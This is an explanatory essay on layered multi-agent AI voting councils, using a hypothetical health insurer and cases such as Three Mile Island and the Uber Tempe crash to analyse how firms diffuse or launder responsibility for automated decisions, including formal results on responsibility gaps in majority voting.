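# Layered AI councils and the shifting of blame away from the firms that build and run them

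## What is a layered AI council, and who stands behind it?

A layered AI council is a set of AI agents that vote in panels, where the results of lower panels become votes or inputs in a higher one. An agent here is a program that gives a task to a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to answer in words) and acts on the answer. A plain AI council has no layers and combines the separate answers or votes of several agents into one decision. People build councils because one model may catch what another missed.

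The worry is that a firm that builds or runs such a council can deflect blame for harm by saying "the council decided". Each layer of votes adds a step between the harm and a person who could explain or remedy it.

### How a council reaches a decision

The software sends the same question to several agents at once, and each answers without seeing the others' answers. Many designs then add a round of review, in which the agents read one another's answers, usually with the names removed, and criticise or rank them. Finally, the system has to turn the many answers into one. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. The agents can vote on the proposed answers, keep discussing until they reach a consensus, or leave the decision to a judge, a designated agent that evaluates the answers and selects the best.

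Agents can vote by approving as many answers as they like, ranking all of them, or dividing a fixed number of points among them. The same opinions can produce different winners under different rules, so someone has to choose the rule before the first vote.

A council is layered when one panel's result feeds into another panel. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a research design in which nested groups of agents each vote by majority and representatives carry their results upward. Appeals can also create layers, when a larger panel reconsiders a smaller one's decision.

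### Which councils actually vote

The best-known design is LLM Council, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published in November 2025. It was a weekend project, and VentureBeat quoted his warning that he would not support it in any way. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces Karpathy's description, in which several models answer a question and then review and rank each other's answers before a "Chairman" model writes the final response.

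Those rankings aren't binding, though they look like votes. In a version of the design from Swarms, a toolkit for building groups of agents, the members rank the answers under shuffled labels. The Chairman then receives every answer under its member's name, together with all the rankings, and writes a new answer from whatever it judges strongest. No step requires it to follow the top-ranked answer. Dataiku's *LLM Council*, a plugin for that company's data software, works similarly, with members who answer and criticise and a Chairman who synthesises. In medical research, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) used an adaptation of Karpathy's code in which four models proposed diagnoses and treatment plans for written eye cases and a chair combined them. The chair was whichever model in the group ranked highest on a public leaderboard.

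Microsoft's product is even less like a vote. In March 2026, Researcher, the research agent in the company's Copilot assistant, gained a feature called Council for customers in an early-access programme. One Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree and differ (gauravanand, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, 2026). According to Microsoft's help page, the user then compares the reports and chooses. The choice is the user's, so it would be odd to say that the council decided if the user acts on a bad report.

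*The Star Chamber* (2026), a tool on Mozilla.ai's blog, sends computer code to several models for review and sorts their complaints by how many models raised each one: all of them, at least two, or only one. Its configuration file sets the consensus threshold, which is two in the published example. The tool only advises, and its author thinks that letting it block a programmer's work would "create false authority".

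GenLayer comes closest to the arrangement that causes the worry. Its documentation, as of June 2026, describes a network that settles automated contracts by a binding vote of AI models. One participant, called a "validator", proposes a result. The others work through the same contract independently and submit encrypted votes, and a majority accepts or rejects the result. Anyone may appeal within a set period to a new, larger panel. Further appeals can follow, and the final round is binding. GenLayer advertises that its judgments come from a varied set of validators "rather than from any one model, operator, or jurisdiction". That may well suit two businesses that distrust each other and want a judge neither of them owns, but it leaves someone harmed by a judgment with no obvious operator to complain to.

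The name "council" is therefore a poor guide to how a product works. Most of these designs synthesise answers, and several leave the choice to a person. The worry about shifting blame is most serious where votes are binding and nobody reviews the result before it takes effect.

### A health insurer with nine agents

Suppose a health insurer uses a council to approve or refuse treatments that doctors request. The council has nine agents in three panels of three. Every agent reads the same file and votes. Each panel decides by majority, and the majority of panels decides the case. A worker then tells the patient the decision.

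This can be done with ordinary technology. CSIRO's *Voting-based Cooperation*, a page on agent design from Australia's national science agency, cites a 2023 experiment in which nine agents simulated a court and the most common vote decided each case. The insurer's version groups the agents into panels, which changes some outcomes. If two panels refuse by two votes to one and the third approves by three to nil, five of the nine agents have voted to approve, but the council refuses because two of the three panels refused.

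Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, worked through this structure exactly. Nine yes-or-no votes can fall in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and in 54 of them the majority of panels disagrees with the majority of agents. Five approvals lose when one panel approves unanimously (three ways to pick it) and each of the other two panels contains exactly one approving agent (three ways each), which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. Swapping "approve" and "refuse" gives another 27. Real agents would not produce every pattern equally often, so this count does not give an error rate.

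If each panel reports its number of approvals instead of only a yes or no, the top level can add up all nine votes, and the discrepancy disappears in all 54 patterns. So when four votes to deny a patient treatment prevail over five to approve it, part of the reason is a setting that someone chose or left at its default.

Several groups of people stand behind the refusal:

- The model developers trained the language models that the agents run on. They know the models' general weaknesses and may never have heard of this insurer.
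- The firm that built the council software wrote the code that divides the agents into panels, counts their votes and passes the results up. It is a developer too, since it made part of the system.
- The insurer's managers bought the council, chose its members, set its thresholds and decided that no doctor would look at a refusal before it went out. The insurer is the deployer, the firm that puts the council to use.
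- The front-line worker tells the patient. She can't change the vote, and she is in danger of becoming a moral crumple zone, a person with little control who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure.

This list may be incomplete. Outside firms often develop or maintain the tools that agents rely on, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such firms can fall outside the main categories of the European Union's AI Act. If the insurer's agents look up treatment guidelines in another company's outdated database, that company has also contributed to the refusal.

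### Four meanings of "responsible"

A firm can admit responsibility in one sense while denying it in another, so it helps to distinguish the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability. They then lose sight of the duty to answer for what happened.

The manager who had the panels report only a yes or no bears some *causal responsibility* for the refusal, because a direct count of the nine votes would have approved the treatment.

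She is *morally responsible*, and so deserves blame, if she knew or should have known that her setting would sometimes lead the council to refuse when a majority favored approval, and if she was free to choose another.

The insurer is *accountable* if it must explain the refusal to the patient or a regulator and face consequences when the explanation is poor.

The insurer is *liable* if the law makes it compensate the patient or pay a penalty. Under some rules, this can happen even if nobody at the insurer was careless.

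These often occur separately. The front-line worker helped determine how the patient got the news, but that doesn't make her blameworthy for the refusal itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ordinary reason, which is that it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided an outcome by acting differently. A manager may also deserve blame even if no court ever orders a payment for it.

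### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is much older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to assign responsibility by rank in the hierarchy or to the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and he wanted to consider each person's responsibility separately.

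Thompson (2017) restates his two-part test in *Designing Responsibility*. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. One bad excuse for avoiding responsibility is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone. An insurer's manager who argues that any rival would have bought the same council is using this excuse. Ignorance is also no excuse when it comes from negligence. Even if an executive did not foresee a particular mistake, she cannot plead ignorance if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson thinks officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the choices they had, which leaves them responsible for the one they made.

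He concedes that after a disaster in a large organisation, each individual's fair share of blame can add up to less than the harm. His remedy is to examine the design of the process and hold responsible those who had the knowledge and power to change a flawed process but did not. This approach is promising for a council because its process consists of written rules and settings, which are easier to inspect than the habits of a government department.

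In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, summarise her four barriers to accountability. The first is many hands. The second is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, so that nobody has to answer for them. The third is "ownership without liability", in which the industry owns its products but denies responsibility for them. The fourth is "computer as scapegoat", in which people blame a machine as if it were a moral actor. Saying "the council decided" shifts blame in the same way, but it seems more respectable than "the computer did it" because a council sounds like a body that deliberated.

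*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that AI agents may compound the problem of many hands, adding one among the agents to the one among designers and operators. A human organisation has a chain of command, but in a system of agents, the agent that assigns the work has nominal authority and little access to the others' reasoning, while the others do the work without access to the whole. This seems right for loosely organised systems in which agents delegate to each other as they go. It fits the insurer less well, because the council's rules fix in advance how much each vote counts, so the problem there is mostly among the people.

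### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson assumes that responsible people exist but are hard to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some machines nobody can justly be held responsible. In his view, a person is responsible only if she has control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do, and neither has enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

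One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a tall building. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the elevator had changed its own settings after installation. Another example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its makers tuned it to avoid missing a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms, and he thinks the programmer who did this as well as anyone could is not to blame for a false alarm.

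Matthias's argument applies only partly to the insurer's council. The part that applies easily is Matthias's point that nobody can read off what a neural network has stored. Language models are neural networks, so the managers can't predict how a given agent will vote on a given file. The cancer example fits less well. Matthias imagined that system in places with no experienced pathologist, and remarked that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could control every one. A health insurer can hire doctors, so if none of them reviews refusals, the likely reason is cost. Matthias counts economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible, but a firm that removes a check to save money has chosen to have less control, which is different from never having had it.

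Matthias and Thompson disagree mainly over what a person must be able to foresee. Matthias considers the reply that makers know their machines statistically, for instance that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance. He rejects it because a statistic doesn't guarantee against a particular error. Thompson requires only that the official should have known that errors of that kind were probable. Thompson's test seems better for the insurer's case, because managers who run thousands of requests through a council know that some refusals will be wrong, even if they can't say which. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warning of the dangers. So there may be a responsibility gap for an individual wrong vote, but not for the decision to let such votes bind patients with no check.

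If so, the more likely problem with the insurer's council is diffusion of responsibility, where several parties are responsible at once and each can blame the others. The model developer can blame the way the insurer used its model, the firm that built the council can blame the thresholds, the managers can blame the software they bought, and the worker on the phone can blame what was on her screen.

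## Where does blame go when an automated system fails?

If everyone behind the insurer's council can blame someone else, a patient may direct their anger at the person nearest the machine, or their anger may never reach anyone who could act on it. The people in charge may also blame the decision on a process they set up themselves. All of this happened long before AI councils, and some of the best-studied cases involve a power station, an aircraft and a test car.

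### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares a worker who absorbs the blame for a failed system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone buckles in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force, but the worker protects the technology and is harmed herself. This can result from how a system divides control and how news outlets cover a disaster, without anyone having planned it.

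Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators, surrounded by alarms, concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

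The operators controlled the pumps, but they had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The designers had decided what the control room would display. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

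Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings opened with the operators' mistakes and left the poor design of control rooms to the end. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", because the equipment was good enough. Humans had also designed the equipment, but as Elish points out, "human error" generally means the operator's error and not the designer's.

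Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's computer normally overrode any move by a pilot that would cause a stall, in which a plane flies too slowly with its nose too high. On this flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so the computer gave the pilots primary control and dropped the protection against stalls. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of what a stall requires. Another pushed it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

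The stall warning made things worse. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Airbus had designed the controls and knew that the sensors on this model could ice up. It had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots.

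Two American rules help explain why pilots so often end up with the blame. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have failed. The flight was French, so these rules explain the general habit of blaming pilots better than this case. An insurer could easily make a similar rule for itself by requiring a worker to click "confirm" on every refusal.

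Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes that mattered, and that the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. She objects that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. She offers no way to measure either share, so it's hard to show that a particular worker got too much blame. The autopilot rule is stronger evidence than the headlines because it assigns fault before anyone has looked at what happened.

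Blame sometimes falls on the machine or its manufacturer rather than the operator. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. The press blamed the computer and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests several reasons for this. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong. And the machine had clearly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 had largely followed its design.

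The insurer's council falls somewhere in between. Its harm would emerge slowly, one patient at a time, with no crash to make the news. But a council that refuses a treatment by a valid majority has worked as designed, so investigators may find no bug to blame. The call-centre worker would probably face patients shouting at her every day over decisions she didn't make, rather than a national scandal. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises an interview study in which workers similarly had to explain and defend an AI system's decisions.

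### The Uber safety driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. The automated system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her or predict that she would enter the car's path. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Uber had disabled that braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", as Fortune (2019) reported, and relied on Vasquez to take over if the automated system failed.

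Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A year later, the county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter quoted in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony that could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

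Authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

Investigators at the NTSB, the US transport safety agency, named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: it had assessed the risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. They traced these failings to an "inadequate safety culture".

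This is only partly a moral crumple zone. Vasquez might have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber also faced some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona. But only Vasquez was criminally punished, even though Uber had decided to disable the brakes and rely on one person's attention. The insurer's front-line worker has a better excuse than Vasquez did, because she has no way to intervene.

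### Accountability sinks

At Three Mile Island and in Tempe, investigators at least examined what the company had done. Many harmful decisions never receive that scrutiny. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on the book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later finds that her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and she has no way to reach the executive.

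According to Davies, a sink must break the link between what happens to the person affected by a decision and how the system runs. The guest, for example, can argue with the clerk for an hour without changing the number of cleaners.

An accountability sink can form without anyone designing it. Davies discusses Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines and was sued by their maker, Dominion. Nobody there seems to have decided to lie. People understood that they had to keep the audience numbers up, and the false stories followed from that. In an interview summarised in McCay's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies describes how complex processes and standard criteria spread responsibility over many layers, until no single person has made the decision.

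Davies also proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that you can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that you can change it. Under this law, the insurer's front-line worker is not accountable, because he can't change anything. Taken literally, though, the law seems to reward managers for giving up the power to overrule the council, since they would then not be accountable for individual cases. But a manager who gives up that power can still alter the thresholds, replace the models or switch the council off, so she is accountable for leaving the system as it is.

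### Agency laundering

In a sink, nobody has to say anything false. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) describes something more active, in which a party attributes its own choice to a process. In the paper's first example, which involves no computers, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but fears the anger of the people who study it. She hands the decision to a committee of colleagues who she knows want the subject gone. When the people who study it complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision.

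On their definition, a party launders its agency when all of these hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that some other process, person or body helps to cause what happens in that area.
3. It credits that process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for things it is morally responsible for.

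The last condition matters most, because honest delegation can look very similar. In a variation, the department head expects any committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. She may still obscure some of her influence, but she only has to explain setting up the committee, and she can do that truthfully.

Uber's pricing is closer to the dishonest version. Its app encouraged drivers to work when it predicted higher "surge" fares. Uber had defined what a surge was and designed the system that paid more for it, but its former chief executive Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and his co-authors don't object in the same way to the app's reminders that a driver was close to her earnings goal, because Uber was open about using those to keep people driving.

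Their Facebook example is less clear-cut. In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let them target antisemites and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook replied that algorithms had generated the categories and that it had never intended this use. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering even if Facebook was merely careless. That stretches the idea, since the department head knew how her committee would vote, while Facebook probably didn't know what its system would suggest. Still, Facebook had chosen to run the system with very little human checking to save money, and it left that choice out of its explanation.

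A firm's attempt to shift blame onto an automated system can also fail. After a rival airline went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply and the company blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms." *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) recounts this reply and tests whether companies can avoid blame in this way.

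### One refusal, three kinds of evasion

The insurer's council could produce all of these at once. Take the case in which the council refused a treatment that five of its nine agents had voted to approve. Suppose that before launch, the managers had tested several sets of models on old files and picked the set that refused most often.

The patient phones to complain. The worker can't explain the council's vote or reverse it, so she apologises. The patient gives the call the lowest rating, and a supervisor speaks to the worker about her manner. She has become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over.

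The software files the patient's complaint under "customer service", which sends it to the people who train call-centre staff. If the patient appeals, the same nine AI agents read the same file again. The patient has no way to reach the managers who picked the models, so the complaints procedure is an accountability sink.

Some months later, a regulator asks the managers why refusals have gone up. They answer that nine independent agents assess every request and that the council decides. This answer meets all five conditions for agency laundering. The managers are responsible for how the insurer treats requests, and they made the council part of the cause of the refusals. They present it as independent, which hides that they chose its members for how they would vote. The regulator therefore gets an account of the voting but none of the managers' reasons.

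Fixing one of these problems would leave the others in place. If the supervisor stopped blaming the worker, complaints would still go to the wrong department. The insurer could send complaints to the managers, who could still mislead the regulator. If the managers admitted how they had picked the models, the patient might still have nobody to appeal to. The problems also occur separately in the real cases. The hotel's accountability sink worked without a false story, while Lufthansa told a story that the competition authority was free to reject. But the three problems reinforce one another, because patients who can't reach the managers can only shout at the worker.

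### Does responsibility drain away along a chain of agents?

A 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade". According to SmarterArticles, this means that moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agentic workflow, a series of tasks that AI agents carry out with some independence.

The image fits best where agents trigger one another in ways nobody planned. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that responsibility then becomes diffuse across the agents' owners, their users and the system's designers. The insurer's council, by contrast, follows fixed rules. Adding a third layer would make it harder to find evidence of the managers' part, but it wouldn't change what they knew or chose, so it's hard to see why they would be any less responsible.

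Contracts also suggest that responsibility does not simply disappear. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analysed the terms of service of AI agents and found that they make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did on its own. If the insurer's contracts follow this pattern, the model developers have already formally passed responsibility to the insurer. The paper considers such terms too crude and suggests distinguishing who started an action, who approved the plan and who carried it out.

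### When is a sink useful?

Some accountability sinks serve a legitimate purpose. A large organisation can't let every unhappy person argue with whoever set the policy. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains that one more AI output may cost very little, but answering for it properly requires attention to the particular case. If an insurer's managers took every call, they would get little else done, and the most persistent callers would do best. It is also somewhat fairer if a worker can't bend the rules, because then she can't bend them for her friends.

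Davies's condition helps to separate useful sinks from evasive ones, because a count of complaints could link patients to managers without every complaint reaching them. Suppose that 300 patients a month win appeals over the same treatment, and that the managers must then review the council's settings. Those patients have affected how the system runs without speaking to a manager. The link is broken if the insurer files their complaints under customer service instead.

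The number of successful appeals is informative only if someone has the authority and the time to reverse a refusal, and the time is harder to provide. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when agents produce decisions much faster than people can check them, approval becomes a formality and reviewers rely on proxies for understanding. If the council refuses 2,000 requests a day and two doctors spend seven hours each reviewing them, each file gets about 25 seconds. The doctors would do more good by carefully reading only the appeals.

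It also matters whether the firm profits from the complaints it doesn't hear. Anonymous marking is a kind of accountability sink, since it stops students from pleading with the examiner, but the examiner gains nothing from a low mark. By contrast, an insurer saves the cost of a treatment whenever it wrongly refuses to cover it and nobody successfully contests the refusal.

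## Does a majority vote leave anyone individually responsible?

The insurer's managers might tell the regulator that no single agent decided the refusal. Under one exact definition of responsibility, they would be right, but the insurer would still be responsible for every refusal its council produces.

### Could anyone have prevented the outcome?

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) start from the principle, examined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible only for things they could have avoided doing. They make this precise by saying that an agent (a person or a program) has *counterfactual responsibility* for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.

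One of their examples is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President authorises the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, standing too far apart for one person to do both jobs. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch alone. If the President gives the order and an officer doesn't turn his key, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying on the ground, since nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, this one doesn't depend on unpredictable machines and can arise among competent adults who understand the rules perfectly.

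Majority votes often leave nobody individually responsible. Suppose the US Senate had only two members, a Republican and a Democrat, who vote by paper ballot, with the Vice President breaking ties. If the senators split, the Vice President is responsible for the result, because she could have chosen either outcome. If both vote no, nobody is responsible, even though the senators agreed. Neither senator could have guaranteed a yes, because changing one vote would only have created a tie for the Vice President to break as she liked, and the Vice President never got to act.

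The insurer's nine agents are in the same position as the senators. An agent that votes to approve can't guarantee approval, because the other two members of its panel can outvote it and the other two panels can outvote its panel. Even an agent whose vote proved pivotal, meaning that the opposite vote would have changed the result, had no strategy that was sure to work, because the agents voted simultaneously. So no agent is counterfactually responsible for anything the council decides.

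The counterfactual test of responsibility may seem too lenient. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three people who vote by ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so none is counterfactually responsible, yet most people would blame all three. An alternative definition, "best-effort" responsibility, matches this judgment. It holds a voter responsible if she passed over the action that gave the cat its best chance. All three voters did so, because a vote to spare the cat could only have helped.

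The best-effort definition seems better for human voters. If a committee at the insurer voted to buy the council, every member who voted in favour bears some responsibility for the purchase, however large the majority. The choice of definition matters less for the nine agents, because there is little point in blaming a program. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that for now responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

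The insurer could shrink the gap, but not close it, by making its agents vote one after another. Jiang and Naumov find that putting decisions in order sometimes works, because whoever acts later knows more about what is still possible. In a panel of three, if the first two agents split, the third settles the verdict and could have settled it the other way. But if the first two both refuse, the third vote no longer matters, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed an approval.

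Jiang and Naumov give a graver example of this. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. If the board says no, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have said no. Nobody is therefore counterfactually responsible for the execution. Voting in turn would also have a practical drawback for the insurer, because agents that see earlier votes may copy them, which defeats much of the purpose of asking nine.

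### The dean and the committee

Naumov and Tao observe that university administrators often hand unpopular decisions to a committee. In their example, a dean can say yes, say no, or refer the matter to three academics, who decide by majority vote on paper ballots. No committee member is ever individually responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because she could have guaranteed either answer at the start.

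An agent who can guarantee either answer at some point is called a *dictator* at that point, whether or not she uses that power. A process is an *elected dictatorship* if, however events unfold, there is a point where some agent is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent each time.

According to one theorem, a process has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem assumes that the decision is yes or no and that everyone knows what happened in earlier steps, though several agents can act at the same time within a step.

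If somebody was a dictator at some point in the process, she could have forced the opposite result, so she is responsible for the actual one. Conversely, a process with no gap must have a dictator. Suppose Ann can force a yes at the first point where anyone can force a result. If she can't also force a no, events can continue so that she gets her yes without ever gaining the power to force a no. Nobody else can force a no while Ann can force a yes, and nobody could force anything before that point, so nobody could have prevented this yes. The process would then have a gap, so Ann must have been able to force either answer, which makes her a dictator.

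The insurer is in the same position as the dean. When a doctor requests a treatment, the insurer can approve it, refuse it or send the file to the council. Since it could have guaranteed an approval, it is counterfactually responsible for every refusal. This is true whatever happens after the insurer hands over the file, so adding more layers of panels would not change its responsibility.

The dean resembles the department head in Rubel and colleagues' example of agency laundering, but she is equally responsible for the result whatever her motive, though an honest dean may well deserve no blame for it. Counterfactual responsibility covers good outcomes too, so an insurer is as responsible for its correct refusals as for its wrong ones. To blame the insurer for a wrong refusal, we also need to know what it knew or should have known.

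### When is the insurer unlike the dean?

The comparison fails if the insurer had no power to decide otherwise. Suppose the company only processes claims for a large employer, and its contract requires it to carry out the council's decisions. It then can't guarantee either an approval or a refusal. If nobody else can overrule the council, no single party is counterfactually responsible for the refusal.

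However, somebody chose that arrangement. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use the term "second-order responsibility" for being responsible for no one being accountable. A reviewer for an academic conference who neglects an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody assigned the paper, the committee chair is second-order responsible. Likewise, an employer that could have insisted on a doctor with the power to overturn refusals, but didn't, is second-order responsible for refusals that nobody could overturn.

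If the chair is ill and nobody has replaced her, we can go up another level. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents act once each in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th level or below. But a person responsible at the third level is responsible only for the fact that nobody was responsible for the lack of a responsible person, and it would be hard to base a penalty on that. The second level seems much more useful because it identifies whoever designed the process.

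It also matters who controls the votes. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three factories around three lakes. The factories take turns dumping their waste, each into one of the two lakes it borders, and two loads in one lake kill the fish. If the first chooses lake A and the second chooses lake C, the third borders only A and C, so it kills fish whatever it does, and no factory is counterfactually responsible. Now suppose one company owns the second and third factories. It can always choose lakes so that no fish die, so it is responsible if any do. If it owns the first and second instead, fish can still die with no one responsible, because the third factory can kill fish whichever lakes the company chooses.

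An insurer that runs all nine agents is like the company with the right pair of factories, because it can do what none of its agents can do alone. GenLayer's validator network may have no such owner. If no operator controls enough votes to settle a case, there is a real gap in responsibility among the operators, and the best candidates to hold responsible are the people who wrote the rules and the businesses that agreed to be bound by them.

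So far we have treated the insurer as a single agent, which assumes that a company can be one. The same problem can arise inside the company. If one executive could have either kept the old system of doctors' reviews or bought the council, she is in the same position as the dean for that choice. If a board of seven decided by majority, no director could have guaranteed a different result, as in the cat example.

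The insurer might also plead ignorance. Naumov and Tao consider a person, Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. They don't hold him responsible for losing, because he had no way to know which straw would win. (Their theorem only partly holds when information is hidden like this. A dictator who knows how to get either result still guarantees that there is no gap, but some processes without such a dictator also have no gap.) The insurer knew it could avoid a refusal by approving the treatment. It looks more like Bob if we ask how it could have avoided a *wrong decision*, because it didn't know which answer was right. Unlike Bob, though, it could have tried to find out by paying a doctor to read the file, and Thompson doesn't accept that kind of ignorance as an excuse.

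Finally, the theorem requires somebody to be responsible for approvals as well as refusals. A patient cares mostly about refusals, and somebody can be responsible for every refusal without being a dictator. Suppose the council could refuse a treatment only if all nine agents agreed. Any agent could then have prevented the refusal by voting to approve, just as either officer could have prevented the launch. If one of the nine voters were a doctor, a human being would be responsible for every refusal. So the gap comes from majority rule, not from the number of voters.

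Naumov and Tao also note that their theorem fails once a third answer, such as "maybe", is possible. This matters because many councils can ask for more information instead of approving or refusing. A reviewer who can send a file back, but can't approve it, is still responsible for a refusal she lets through.

### Is it bad for several parties to be responsible?

If a doctor can overturn the council's refusals, both she and the insurer could have prevented any refusal that stands. This is diffusion of responsibility, which Naumov and Tao (2025) illustrate in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* with a bill that Congress passes and the President vetoes. If Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him.

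A theorem shows that a process which never diffuses responsibility must be an elected dictatorship, and that with only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But an elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. The American system does, and it counts as an elected dictatorship because Congress can guarantee either that a bill passes or that it fails.

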